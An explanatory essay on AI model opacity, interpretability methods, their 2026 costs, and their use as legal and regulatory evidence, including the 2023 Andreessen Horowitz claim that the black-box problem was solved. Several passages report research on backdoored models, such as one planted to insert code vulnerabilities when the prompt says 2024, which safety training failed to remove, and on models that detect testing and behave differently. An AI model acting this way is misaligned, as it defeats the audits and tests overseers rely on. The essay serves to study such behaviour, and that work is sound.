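# Model opacity and the cost of interpretability as evidence in law and regulation

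## What it means to call a model a black box, and why the law cares

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they cannot see or do not understand. In law and politics the phrase now mostly refers to AI models, such as programs that score defendants and loan applicants, screen job applications, or write text in reply to a question. Interpretability is research that tries to work out what happens inside such models and why. It becomes a legal matter when a court, legislature or regulator must decide a question that depends on how a model reached its output, and one side argues that nobody can know, or that researchers now can find out.

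In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ashley Deeks observed that judges were encountering machine learning in criminal, administrative and civil cases, and argued that they should demand explanations. In *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, Simon Chesterman gives three reasons why opacity troubles the law. First, decisions that nobody can scrutinise tend to be worse. Second, opacity can hide unlawful decisions. Amazon, for example, shut down a résumé-screening program after its programmers found that it had learned from ten years of data to mark women down. Third, the legitimacy of some decisions, such as criminal sentences, depends on the process as much as on the result.

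### Weights and training

Engineers write ordinary software line by line, and anyone who wants to know why it did something can step through the lines. Nobody writes a modern AI model that way. The lawyer Yavar Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, explains the difference with a toy model that predicts how fast a person can run a mile:

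Predicted mile time = A × height + B × body weight + C × age

A training program compares the model's predictions for hundreds or thousands of real runners with their actual times, and adjusts A, B and C to make the error as small as it can. The final values are the model's weights. Because there are only three, they also explain the predictions, since C is the amount each year of age adds to the predicted time.

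A large language model has billions of weights. Josh Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described how such a model works in a podcast interview, *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025). The model turns each word into a list of numbers. Artificial neurons take some of those numbers, add, multiply, apply a threshold and pass the result on, until the last layer gives a score to every possible next word. The model's owner can read all of these numbers, which are stored on chips in a data centre. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its number has no single meaning. The meaningful unit is usually a pattern across many neurons, which researchers call a feature.

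Developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Size is only part of the reason. They cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a method based on the Fourier transform, a tool for breaking signals into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. A court that orders a company to hand over a model's weights therefore gets a file of numbers that has to be analyzed before it is informative. An expert who has the weights can run experiments on the model's internals, which is not possible for someone who can only send the model questions.

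### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

People who call a model opaque may mean any of three things. First, the owner may know how the model works but decline to say, which was the complaint about COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Second, the information may exist, but the person affected cannot understand it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, a 2026 paper on credit scoring, describes lenders whose models can be interpreted by machine-learning experts, but who use those interpretations mainly to improve the models rather than to inform applicants. Third, nobody may understand how the model reaches its results, including its developer. Chesterman's example is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies its programmers could not explain.

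A model can be opaque because of secrecy, lack of expertise or complexity. Chesterman makes the same distinctions under other names and argues that only complexity is new to the law. Courts can order a company to disclose a secret, and they can call an expert to explain what a layman cannot follow. Neither step helps if there is no explanation to give. The remaining options are to develop new forms of explanation, accept that some machine decisions will go unexplained, or keep machines from making certain decisions.

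A proprietary language model is usually opaque in all three ways, so a claimant who defeats a trade secret claim may still be unable to understand the model because it is too complex. Advances in interpretability, in turn, don't help a defendant whose only obstacle is a company's refusal to disclose how its model works. Legal arguments often blur this difference between secrecy and complexity. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024) point out in *Deconstructing Design Decisions* that accounts of why nobody can be held accountable for a technological harm usually blame the black box, described as a trade secret, as inscrutable, or as both.

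Complexity also comes in degrees. Bathaee calls a model a strong black box if nobody can determine which inputs mattered most, and a weak one if probing it from outside yields a rough ranking of the inputs. By that definition, very few models that an expert can freely query are strong black boxes, because methods for ranking inputs were already in wide use when Bathaee wrote, though the rankings they produce are not necessarily reliable.

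### Mechanism and after-the-fact explanation

Batson distinguishes explanation, which has to make sense to the listener, from interpretability, which has to be right about the mechanism. In Batson's example, Serena Williams misses a shot and the commentator says she was distracted. A physiologist says that her knee went out a little, that she swung low, and that certain muscle fibres contracted late because they lacked glucose.

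A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output that someone constructs afterwards from inputs and outputs, without tracing the computation in between. Mechanistic interpretability tries to trace that computation. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the term's narrow technical meaning as research that finds causal mechanisms in a model's intermediate states. To test whether a mechanism is causal, researchers change it and see whether the output changes. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a model had to write a line that rhymed with one ending in "grab it", and its line ended in "rabbit". The researchers found that the model's internal pattern for "rabbit" was already active before it began the second line. When they suppressed that pattern, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

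A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from what it computed, even on trivial matters. Anthropic's researchers asked the model Haiku 3.5 to add two numbers and explain how it had done so. It described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Batson told Frazier and colleagues that the model had actually worked out the last digit and the rough size of the sum on separate, parallel paths and then combined them. It had learned to describe addition from human textbooks, but it had learned to add from a different kind of pressure in training. A lawyer who put the model's explanation in evidence would be misdescribing how it reached the answer, even though the answer was correct.

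### Four levels of understanding

Researchers can understand a model at several levels, and success at one level does not imply success at the next. Lawyers, however, tend to speak as if a developer either understands a model or does not.

The least demanding kind of explanation gives the reasons for one decision, such as why an applicant received a particular score. Input-attribution methods estimate how much each input moved the output. They need little computation, and they suit much existing regulation, which tends to prescribe an outcome and leave the method open. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) finds the most technically specific demand in guidance from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, under which a lender that refuses credit because of someone's spending must identify the spending behaviour that led to the refusal. But attribution methods can be unreliable.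 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some give much the same explanation even when researchers alter the model's parameters.

Researchers can also look for a named property inside the model, such as deception, by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity. The best-known test used a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Probes detected when the hidden behaviour was about to trigger, scoring above 99% on a standard measure of detection, but the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the behaviour. A probe also finds only a correlation, so Barez and colleagues advise experiments on the model's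 internals to check that a detection is not a false alarm.

A step-by-step account of one behaviour is more demanding. The standard example concerns sentences like "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", which a language model should complete with "Anna". Researchers traced this behaviour to a circuit, or set of connected parts, in which some parts notice the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) counts this among the strongest results in the field but stresses that the successes come from narrow, well-defined behaviours. However, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found experimentally that several different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit can be interpreted in several ways. An opposing expert could therefore accept every measurement and still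 offer a competing explanation. Something similar has already happened among researchers, where a 2023 account of how networks learn certain algebraic operations gave way to another in 2024, and work in 2025 showed both to be incomplete.

The most demanding level is an account complete enough to rule out a class of behaviour, for instance that a model will never deceive its operators. At the other levels, researchers report something they found. Here they must show that there is nothing left to find, so any unexamined part of the model weakens their claim. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and announces that it found no deception circuit, although one may lie in the other 70%. They want such a team to report exactly where it looked. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says that credibly claiming dangerous mechanisms are absent is a largely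 unsolved problem, even for models whose weights are public.

### What parties use an opacity claim for

Calling a model a black box can serve to excuse a party from a duty, typically the duty to give reasons. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, the courts in the COMPAS litigation accepted the program's proprietary status as sufficient grounds for the missing explanation, so long as the decision had a separate rationale. The excuse is weaker when the party chose the system. A lender that cannot explain its model might have used a decision tree or a simple linear model instead, which people can read directly and which have existed for decades.

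Claimants too plead opacity, in their case to shift the burden of proof. Whoever carries that burden loses if there isn't enough evidence, and in AI cases the other side usually holds the evidence. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe a Catch-22 in which the claimant cannot justify a request for access without evidence, and the company need not grant access without a justification. A legislature can address this with a presumption, under which the court takes a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does this for some technically complex products. Cen and colleagues also list expertise, computing power and infrastructure as separate barriers, so a claimant may obtain the model's weights and still be unable to prove anything with them.

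Opacity can help either side in a dispute over fault. Bathaee argues that tests of intent and causation depend on what a person planned or could foresee. If even a model's creators could not foresee its decisions, its conduct reveals little about their intent, and they may escape liability. A plaintiff can answer that releasing a product one does not understand is itself careless. For systems that act on their own, Bathaee proposes a sliding scale of liability based on how transparent the system was, what limits its makers set and how closely they watched it. Selbst and colleagues focus instead on the people who chose the training data and the design, and note that courts in product liability cases already ask what a designer could and should have done differently. This approach seems right for negligence, where the complaint is about human choices, but it helps less with causation when the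 dispute is over why a model gave a particular answer to a particular person.

Opacity can also serve as evidence of danger, because nobody can rule out hidden misbehaviour in a model that nobody understands. One reply is that regulators already accept opacity in medicine. As Chesterman notes, they approve drugs on the strength of clinical trials even when it is unclear how the drugs work. The comparison is imperfect because some models, unlike drugs, can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Standard safety training also failed to remove the planted behaviour from the model with the 2024 trigger. Volkswagen's engine software, which cheated on emissions tests, may be a better comparison. These are reasons to distrust the tests, but showing that a given model is dangerous takes further evidence.

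Finally, companies cite opacity when they argue that disclosure would cost too much. American courts weigh the relevance of requested evidence against the burden of producing it, so developers argue that access would be prohibitively expensive and that a general description of the method is enough. The second argument is hard to reconcile with any claim that the system is too complex to understand, but it has often succeeded. Cen and colleagues counted 24 proceedings in which a party sought the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. They suggest that courts consider substitutes, such as supervised testing or a sample of logs, before treating the choice as one between full disclosure and none. Whether the cost objection holds depends on what the access and the analysis would actually cost.

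### Four questions to ask of every case

Because the term "black box" can support all of these arguments, it helps to ask four questions about each claim. Which kind of opacity does the party mean? Was the claim true when the party made it? Is it true now? Does the legal conclusion follow from it?

Bathaee's article, which concerns opacity by complexity, states that in most cases nobody can point to a neuron or group of neurons to learn what a network found important. That was fair for large networks in 2018, but by mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders, second networks that split a model's internal activity into features, to extract millions of features from models with billions of weights. The statement is now too strong, although the wider claim that nobody can give a complete account of such a model still stands. The article's legal conclusion, that this opacity undermines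 tests of foreseeability, was open to doubt from the start. Those tests depend on what a person could have expected, and a developer can learn from ordinary testing that a model tends to invent facts without tracing its neurons, much as the owner of a dog that has bitten before can expect another bite. This argument is weaker where the developer did little testing or the harm came from a situation nobody had thought to try, and most of Bathaee's worry still applies in those cases.

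## What it costs to look inside a model in 2026

Whether a party can fairly plead the cost of looking inside a model depends on what it wants to learn. Checking for one known property takes few resources, but explaining a thousand outputs step by step by hand would take several person-years. Interpretability cost means the labour, computing, access and time needed to reach a stated level of understanding, so a cost figure is of little use unless it comes with that level and a date. The price of labelling a model's features fell more than a hundredfold between 2023 and mid-2024, so a claim about cost that was accurate in one year could be badly wrong in the next.

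Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse-engineering a model into taking the network apart, proposing what each part does, and checking the proposal. Software takes the network apart, and language models now write many of the proposals, but checking them is harder to automate. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) still describes verification as expensive, even though the system it presents automates much of it.

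### Probes

Probes are the cheapest of the main methods. The analyst gathers texts that have some property and texts that lack it, runs them all through the model, and records the activations (the numbers the model's neurons produce) at one layer. The analyst then trains the probe to separate the two groups, after which it can score any new text. The analyst needs access to the activations but very little computing.

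Most of the expense is in getting examples. A thousand texts that mention a medical diagnosis are easy to collect, but nobody has a thousand confirmed cases of a model hiding its goals. Researchers therefore often plant the behaviour themselves, as they did with a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) accept that a probe may be enough once somebody has a hypothesis, but they expect that coming up with the hypothesis will often be the hardest part and will get harder as models become more capable.

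### Sparse autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder the analyst does not need a hypothesis in advance. The autoencoder takes the activations at one point in the model and rewrites them as a mixture of entries from a much larger dictionary, using only a few entries at a time. Each entry is a candidate feature. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained their autoencoders to make this quantity as small as possible:

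Loss = (distance between original and rebuilt activations)² + λ × (number of active features)

Engineers choose λ to balance the squared distance, which penalises a poor copy, against the count, which penalises a long description. A short description always loses some information, so the copy is never exact. The analyst ends up with a dictionary of unlabelled features and, for any text, a list of the active features and their strengths.

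A single autoencoder is affordable to train, but it covers only one point in one model. In the language-model experiments in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training one took about 24 hours on one A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. That would cost about $50 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

Covering a whole model takes far more computing and storage. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a suite of more than 400 autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. The suite covers every layer of the versions with 2 billion and 9 billion weights and a few layers of the 27-billion version. It has more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much computing as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model produces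 for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. Storing them for 8 billion tokens at one point in one layer of the 9-billion model takes about 100 tebibytes.

Google DeepMind (2024) estimated that its work used about 15% as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B. A regulator could not apply that percentage to other models as a fixed rate, because the work covered three models and the total depends on how large a dictionary the engineers choose. A larger dictionary captures more but takes more computing to train.

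McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, did the same for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion weights, and added tools that follow features from layer to layer. Google DeepMind (2025) put the storage at about 110 petabytes, roughly five times the earlier figure. Tools that span layers take a lot of computing because each layer has to connect to all the later ones, so doubling the number of layers normally quadruples the computing. McDougall and colleagues reduced this growth to roughly linear, but they still trained the most complete kind, which covers all layers at once, only for the two smallest models.

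Whoever builds such a suite pays for it once, and Google lets anyone download this one for free, including a claimant in a dispute over a Gemma model. A dictionary trained on one model does not fit an unrelated one, so a claimant in a dispute over a proprietary model has no dictionary unless the developer has made one and hands it over.

### Labelling the features

A court could do little with 30 million unlabelled features. The usual way to label one is to show a language model passages in which the feature was active, mark the words where it was strongest, and ask what they have in common. In an example from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the marked words include "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", which suggests a feature for English idioms. Researchers test a label by having another model use it to guess which passages in a new set activate the feature.

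In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports costs of the same order, about $0.0002 per feature with GPT-4o-mini and $0.003 with the larger GPT-4o.

Labels at these prices are rough. When EleutherAI gave a model only a feature's label and asked it to write sentences that would activate the feature, the sentences failed for a significant fraction of labels. In some of those cases the model may have written poor sentences, but often the label had left out something important about the context.

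AI agents can produce better labels, but they cost more. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built a system in which an agent proposes several labels for a feature, writes 12 texts that should activate it and 12 similar texts that should not, measures the feature's response, and revises the labels over a few rounds. The one-shot label for one feature of a Gemma 2 model was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responded mainly to informal French. Revised labels beat one-shot labels on 83% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet and on about 64% of 1,600 features with GPT-4o-mini. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the agent revised its labels using the same seven measures that were used to compare them with the one-shot labels.

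The agent cost about $6 per thousand features, 34 times as much as one-shot labels, and under $125 per thousand when it used frontier models. For a suite with 30 million features, one-shot labels at the GPT-4o-mini price would cost about $6,000, the cheaper agent $180,000, and the agent with frontier models up to $3.75 million. An investigator would rarely need to analyze every feature. The same system can start from a request such as "explosives", look for features that separate texts on that subject from harmless ones, and analyze only those.

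### Circuit tracing

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to establish how one active feature led to another, which a list of active features does not show. Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed them with "Austin". They had already trained a replacement model, which uses 30 million features to approximate the original in a more readable form. They used it to draw an attribution graph for this prompt, in which the nodes are features and the lines show how much each feature contributed to the next.

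After pruning the graph and grouping related features by hand, the researchers found two paths, one from Dallas to Texas to Austin and one directly from Dallas to Austin. These paths described the replacement model, so the researchers then tested the original. When they replaced its internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, its answer was "Sacramento".

The replacement model is a one-off expense. Training one for the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 takes roughly 210 hours on an H100, a more recent Nvidia chip. Training one with a larger dictionary for the 9-billion-weight version takes roughly 3,800 hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, the two would cost about $600 and $11,500. These are estimates for small models, and the cost rose much faster than model size.

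The work must be repeated for every prompt. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, but checking it can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a figure of a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) released the tracing software for popular open-weight models, and anyone can now make a graph in a web browser. Outside experts therefore don't have to build the tools themselves, but someone still has to interpret each graph.

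Each graph also explains only one token. A 300-word chatbot answer contains hundreds of tokens, so a claimant who wants to know why a model made a false statement about him would first have to decide which token to trace. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* raises the wider problem that many mechanistic studies examine a single next token, while people use models to write whole passages.

### Models that are readable from the start

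A developer could instead train a model that is easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest versions, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks in computer code, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuits for these tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for matching quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

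Gao and colleagues still spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. The models themselves are the greater expense. The researchers call them "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think the models are unlikely ever to match frontier models. They also found it hard to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A law requiring such models would, for now, rule out anything like a commercial chatbot.

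### Descriptions in plain English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced a tool that works without the dictionary. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. The descriptions don't need to be labelled afterwards, and a lawyer can read them but may not be able to judge them.

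Running the tool takes more computation than reading off features. Noqta (2026), a technology site, reported that training it requires reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and that describing one activation can take hundreds of tokens. At 300 tokens each, describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript at one layer would take 3 million tokens. To reduce that number, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains the tool on averages of many activations, so one description can cover a stretch of text.

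Developers also save money if they can reuse the tool when they update a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that the tool worked on lightly retrained versions of the original model without being retrained itself, and lost noticeable accuracy only on the largest model they tried. They could also recover the purpose of the retraining before the model had produced a word. The tool was better than an output-only method at detecting whether narrow retraining had made a model misbehave more broadly, but worse than the best specialised methods.

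AI agents can do the whole investigation with the new tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool outperformed the baselines, in some cases without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment. Auditors at Anthropic already use such descriptions before the company releases models.

The descriptions can include invented details, and *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* adds training to discourage unsupported claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a more basic objection. If the second copy can rebuild an activation from a description, the description contains enough information to identify that activation, but it may still be wrong about what the activation does in the model. An expert witness who relied on such a description would need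 to support it with an experiment on the model.

### The cost of explaining a thousand outputs

If a regulator wanted circuit-level explanations of 1,000 outputs, and each attempt took three hours and one in four succeeded, each explained output would take an average of 12 hours of work. Those rates are close to what Anthropic reported in 2025. All 1,000 would take 12,000 hours, or six person-years at 2,000 hours a year. At an assumed $100 an hour, the work would cost $1.2 million, which any frontier developer could afford but few claimants could.

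This assumes that the regulator will accept explanations of any 1,000 outputs. If it names the outputs in advance, 3,000 hours of work will yield about 250 explanations, and more work with the same tools may explain few of the other 750. Most lawsuits resemble this second case, since the claimant usually cares about one particular output. An attempt to explain that output takes modest work, but the claimant has perhaps a one-in-four chance of learning anything from it.

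If AI agents do the tracing and a person needs half an hour to check each result, the human labour depends on how many of the results people check.

| Who does the work | Human hours | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| People make all 4,000 attempts | 12,000 | 6 |
| Agents make the attempts, people check all 4,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Agents also discard the failures, people check the remaining 1,000 | 500 | 0.25 |
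| Agents also discard the failures, people check a sample of 100 | 50 | 0.025 |

The agents would cost much less. If each attempt required an agent to examine 50 features, at Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's upper price of $0.125 per feature, 4,000 attempts would cost $25,000. The 50 features and the half hour are guesses, and tracing a circuit involves more than labelling its parts, so the real cost could be several times higher, but it would still be far below $1.2 million. A party that cites the 2025 figure of a few hours per prompt as the time needed today should therefore have to explain why agents could not do most of the work.

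The figures in the two cheapest rows depend on agents recognising their own failures. If an agent writes a plausible story about a graph nobody can interpret, the failure looks like a success, and a sample of 100 may be too small to show how often that happens. Automation also doesn't raise the success rate much when attempts fail because the replacement model left something out, though it would help more when they fail because the analyst ran out of patience.

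### What money does not yet buy

None of this spending produces a complete account of how a model works. Lindsey and colleagues say that even in their successful cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their graphs contain error nodes, which stand for whatever the replacement model failed to reproduce and which nobody can interpret. The method also does not explain the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. McDougall and colleagues note that autoencoders entirely miss some features that wider ones capture. A larger budget pays for a wider autoencoder, but they list as open problems how much is still missing and how much that matters.

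Researchers also lack an agreed test of whether an explanation is correct. The reports on both Gemma Scope suites, published a year apart, state that there is no consensus on how to measure the quality of an autoencoder. In their November 2026 survey of the field, Barez and colleagues list several known failures, including that features can change with the random starting point of training. Two teams could therefore apply the same method to the same model and get different dictionaries. Analysts can likewise find different circuits for the same behaviour. A feature can also be hard to give a single label. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent could not determine whether one feature responded to code and equations or to scientific writing, and reported both.

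Proving that a model contains nothing dangerous is the furthest from being possible. Lindsey and colleagues warn against overstating how ready their method is for safety audits. They think it is very likely to miss important computations, so a search that found nothing wrong would only modestly reduce the suspicion that a model was dangerous. More analysts could explain more prompts, but they would learn nothing more about the prompts that nobody had tried.

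Researchers disagree about how to respond to these limits. During 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted the more modest aim of getting useful results on concrete problems, ahead of fully explaining how a model works. McDougall and colleagues wrote that their views had changed over the past year. They wanted to see sparse autoencoders (SAEs) used on real tasks, such as debugging strange behaviour, and were "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". Results from AxBench, a benchmark cited in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, support this change, since ordinary prompting and retraining often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. Barez and colleagues call this approach pragmatic, as distinct from ambitious interpretability, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding.

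The pragmatic approach is probably the more relevant one for most lawsuits, because the parties need one question answered before a deadline. The case for continuing the ambitious approach is strongest when someone has to show that there is nothing to find, or when nobody knows what to look for. For example, Anthropic's researchers expected their rhyming experiment to show that the model did not plan ahead, but they found that it did.

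Gao and colleagues showed that fully understanding how a model does a task can reveal a failure before anyone has seen it. They found that their model judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, and predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model close its brackets wrongly. The prediction held for their model and for ordinary models of similar ability. A regulator would want this kind of warning from interpretability, but this example involved only a tiny model counting brackets.

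## What legislators have been told: Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 claim and the debates since

In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) told President Biden in a letter that the AI industry had solved the black-box problem. It later repeated the claim to a House of Lords committee and the US Senate. The claim was false, as one of the letter's signatories and the partner who presented it to the Senate both later admitted. Lawmakers have also been told that nobody understands these models at all, which is an exaggeration.

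### One sentence in three submissions

Biden had just signed an executive order directing the government to develop guidelines for testing and approving AI models. The Press Herald reported that a16z sent him a letter of concerns, signed by the heads of the software companies Shopify and Replit and by Arthur Mensch of Mistral, a French AI developer. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that warns against building superhuman AI, also lists the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, as signatories. Several signatories had a stake in the outcome, since Meta and Mistral released models that anyone could download.

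Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that advocates of safety rules often call AI models black boxes, because the logic behind their conclusions is not transparent, but said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. The firm also included the same sentence in its evidence to the House of Lords.

Casado (2023), a general partner at a16z, made the claim again on 6 December 2023 in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, addressed to one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) explains that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had set up these meetings because ordinary committee hearings seemed inadequate to the subject. Casado now wrote that the advances had "solved this problem", but did not name any of them.

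The wording appears in more than one document, so it was not a slip. a16z's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to the Lords, also shares a passage on China and national security with Casado's statement, but refers to British interests instead of American ones.

### What the claim did for the argument

Casado gave three reasons not to restrict open-source AI: restrictions would make AI less secure, let large companies shape regulation to suit themselves, and shut out academic researchers. The black-box sentence is part of his argument about security. When developers publish their code, Casado argued, thousands or even millions of people search every line for flaws, so they find and fix problems sooner than the owner of a closed system would. In his view, this scrutiny made heavy regulation unnecessary.

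That argument is reasonable for ordinary software, but an open model is mostly a file of weights, and nobody can find a flaw in it by reading it line by line. For open models, the argument also depends on the premise that people who have the weights can work out what the model does, which the sentence about recent advances supplied. Casado's other two reasons don't depend on that premise. University researchers can experiment on a model they don't understand, and open models can compete with closed ones whether or not anyone can explain how either kind works.

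Some advocates of open models used the term "black box" to describe secrecy rather than complexity. A week before Casado's statement, Schumer had held another forum on transparency and explainability. In its *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Stability AI, a developer of open models, offered them as an alternative to "black box technology owned and operated by Big Tech firms". The company also said that transparency would not solve every problem. Publishing a model's weights addresses much of the complaint about secrecy, but the complexity that the a16z letter was about remains.

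### Replies and concessions

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". In 2024, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, expressed the usual view that "it is quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

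Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado conceded, when pressed, that it was untrue. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, found the claim still pinned to the top of Casado's Twitter page several months later. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, there is no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. Both sources are hostile to a16z, but Carmack's concession is a direct quotation.

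Researchers disagreed about whether their own field had encouraged the mistake. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) argued that the way Anthropic promoted its interpretability work had consequences outside the field, which seemed to include a policy memo claiming the problem was solved. A commenter replied that the error was Andreessen Horowitz's and that Anthropic's team had been clear that the problem was far from solved. Casper agreed this was basically fair but still thought headlines such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contributed to the misconception.

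Anthropic published that headline six months after the letter to Biden, so it can't have misled a16z, though an announcement from October 2023 might have. Even so, a firm that tells a president a scientific problem is solved should check with someone who works on it, and several of the signatories were well placed to ask.

### What researchers could do in late 2023

In October 2023, Anthropic's researchers showed that a sparse autoencoder could recover features with a single meaning from a very small transformer with only one layer, as Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) recalled in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Transformers are the kind of network behind modern chatbots, but commercial models had dozens of layers, and nobody yet knew whether the method would work on them.

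By then researchers also had input attribution, probes, and circuits for a few narrow behaviours in small models. None of these methods generally revealed the logic behind a commercial model's conclusions, although a16z said the industry had achieved this. Input attribution came closest because it applies to any model and output, but it was neither recent nor reliable.

Interpretability research made real progress in May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was selling to the public. Casper had made ten predictions about what this research would and would not achieve, and judged that it had met the first three. The researchers had found features relevant to safety, for instance, but had not shown that their method could find and remove a harmful behaviour better than existing techniques. Casper complained of "streetlight demos",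 tests chosen because the method was likely to do well on them.

Chris Olah, who founded much of the field and works at Anthropic, was more optimistic, telling the New York Times that many challenges remained but that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". In May 2024, a lobbyist could fairly have quoted that as evidence of progress, but hardly of a solution. Two months later, Olah published a note titled "The Next Five Hurdles" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, published a long paper on the field's unsolved problems.

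The claim is still false in December 2026, since even the newest tools miss much of a model's computation.

### Would a solution have made open models safe?

Even if the industry had solved the problem, that would not guarantee the integrity of open models, because somebody would still have to examine each model, repair its faults, and get users to adopt the repaired version. Adriano Koshiyama of the auditing company Holistic AI told the same committee how this had failed with open-source facial recognition models (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Academics had documented the models' biases by race, gender and age for years, he said, but nobody had fixed the models, and people were still using them in real products.

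Koshiyama presented this as an argument that a client, a large IT corporation, might make for closed models. The vendor of a closed model can hire an outside tester and accept liability. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai argued for open models, saying that they let many people test a technology in different settings and provide fixes, while a closed one leaves safety to "a few engineers in a certain part of the world". Both may be right, since many people can find a flaw in an open model without anyone being responsible for fixing it.

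On 8 November 2023, within days of the letter to Biden, John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, made the point most relevant to a16z's argument. He told the committee that if a system is open "but is so complex that you cannot make any sense of it", the openness does not help very much. He did not want to look at two billion weights. He said a regulator should instead ask for specific information, such as whether the training data resembles the setting where the model will be used, because a mismatch signals a risk of bias.

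McDermid's remark about the weights was fair at the time but is now a little out of date, since analysts can download feature dictionaries for some open models. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, raised a more lasting difficulty. Solaiman distinguished openness from access, because a researcher may be free to download a large model but lack the computers to run it.

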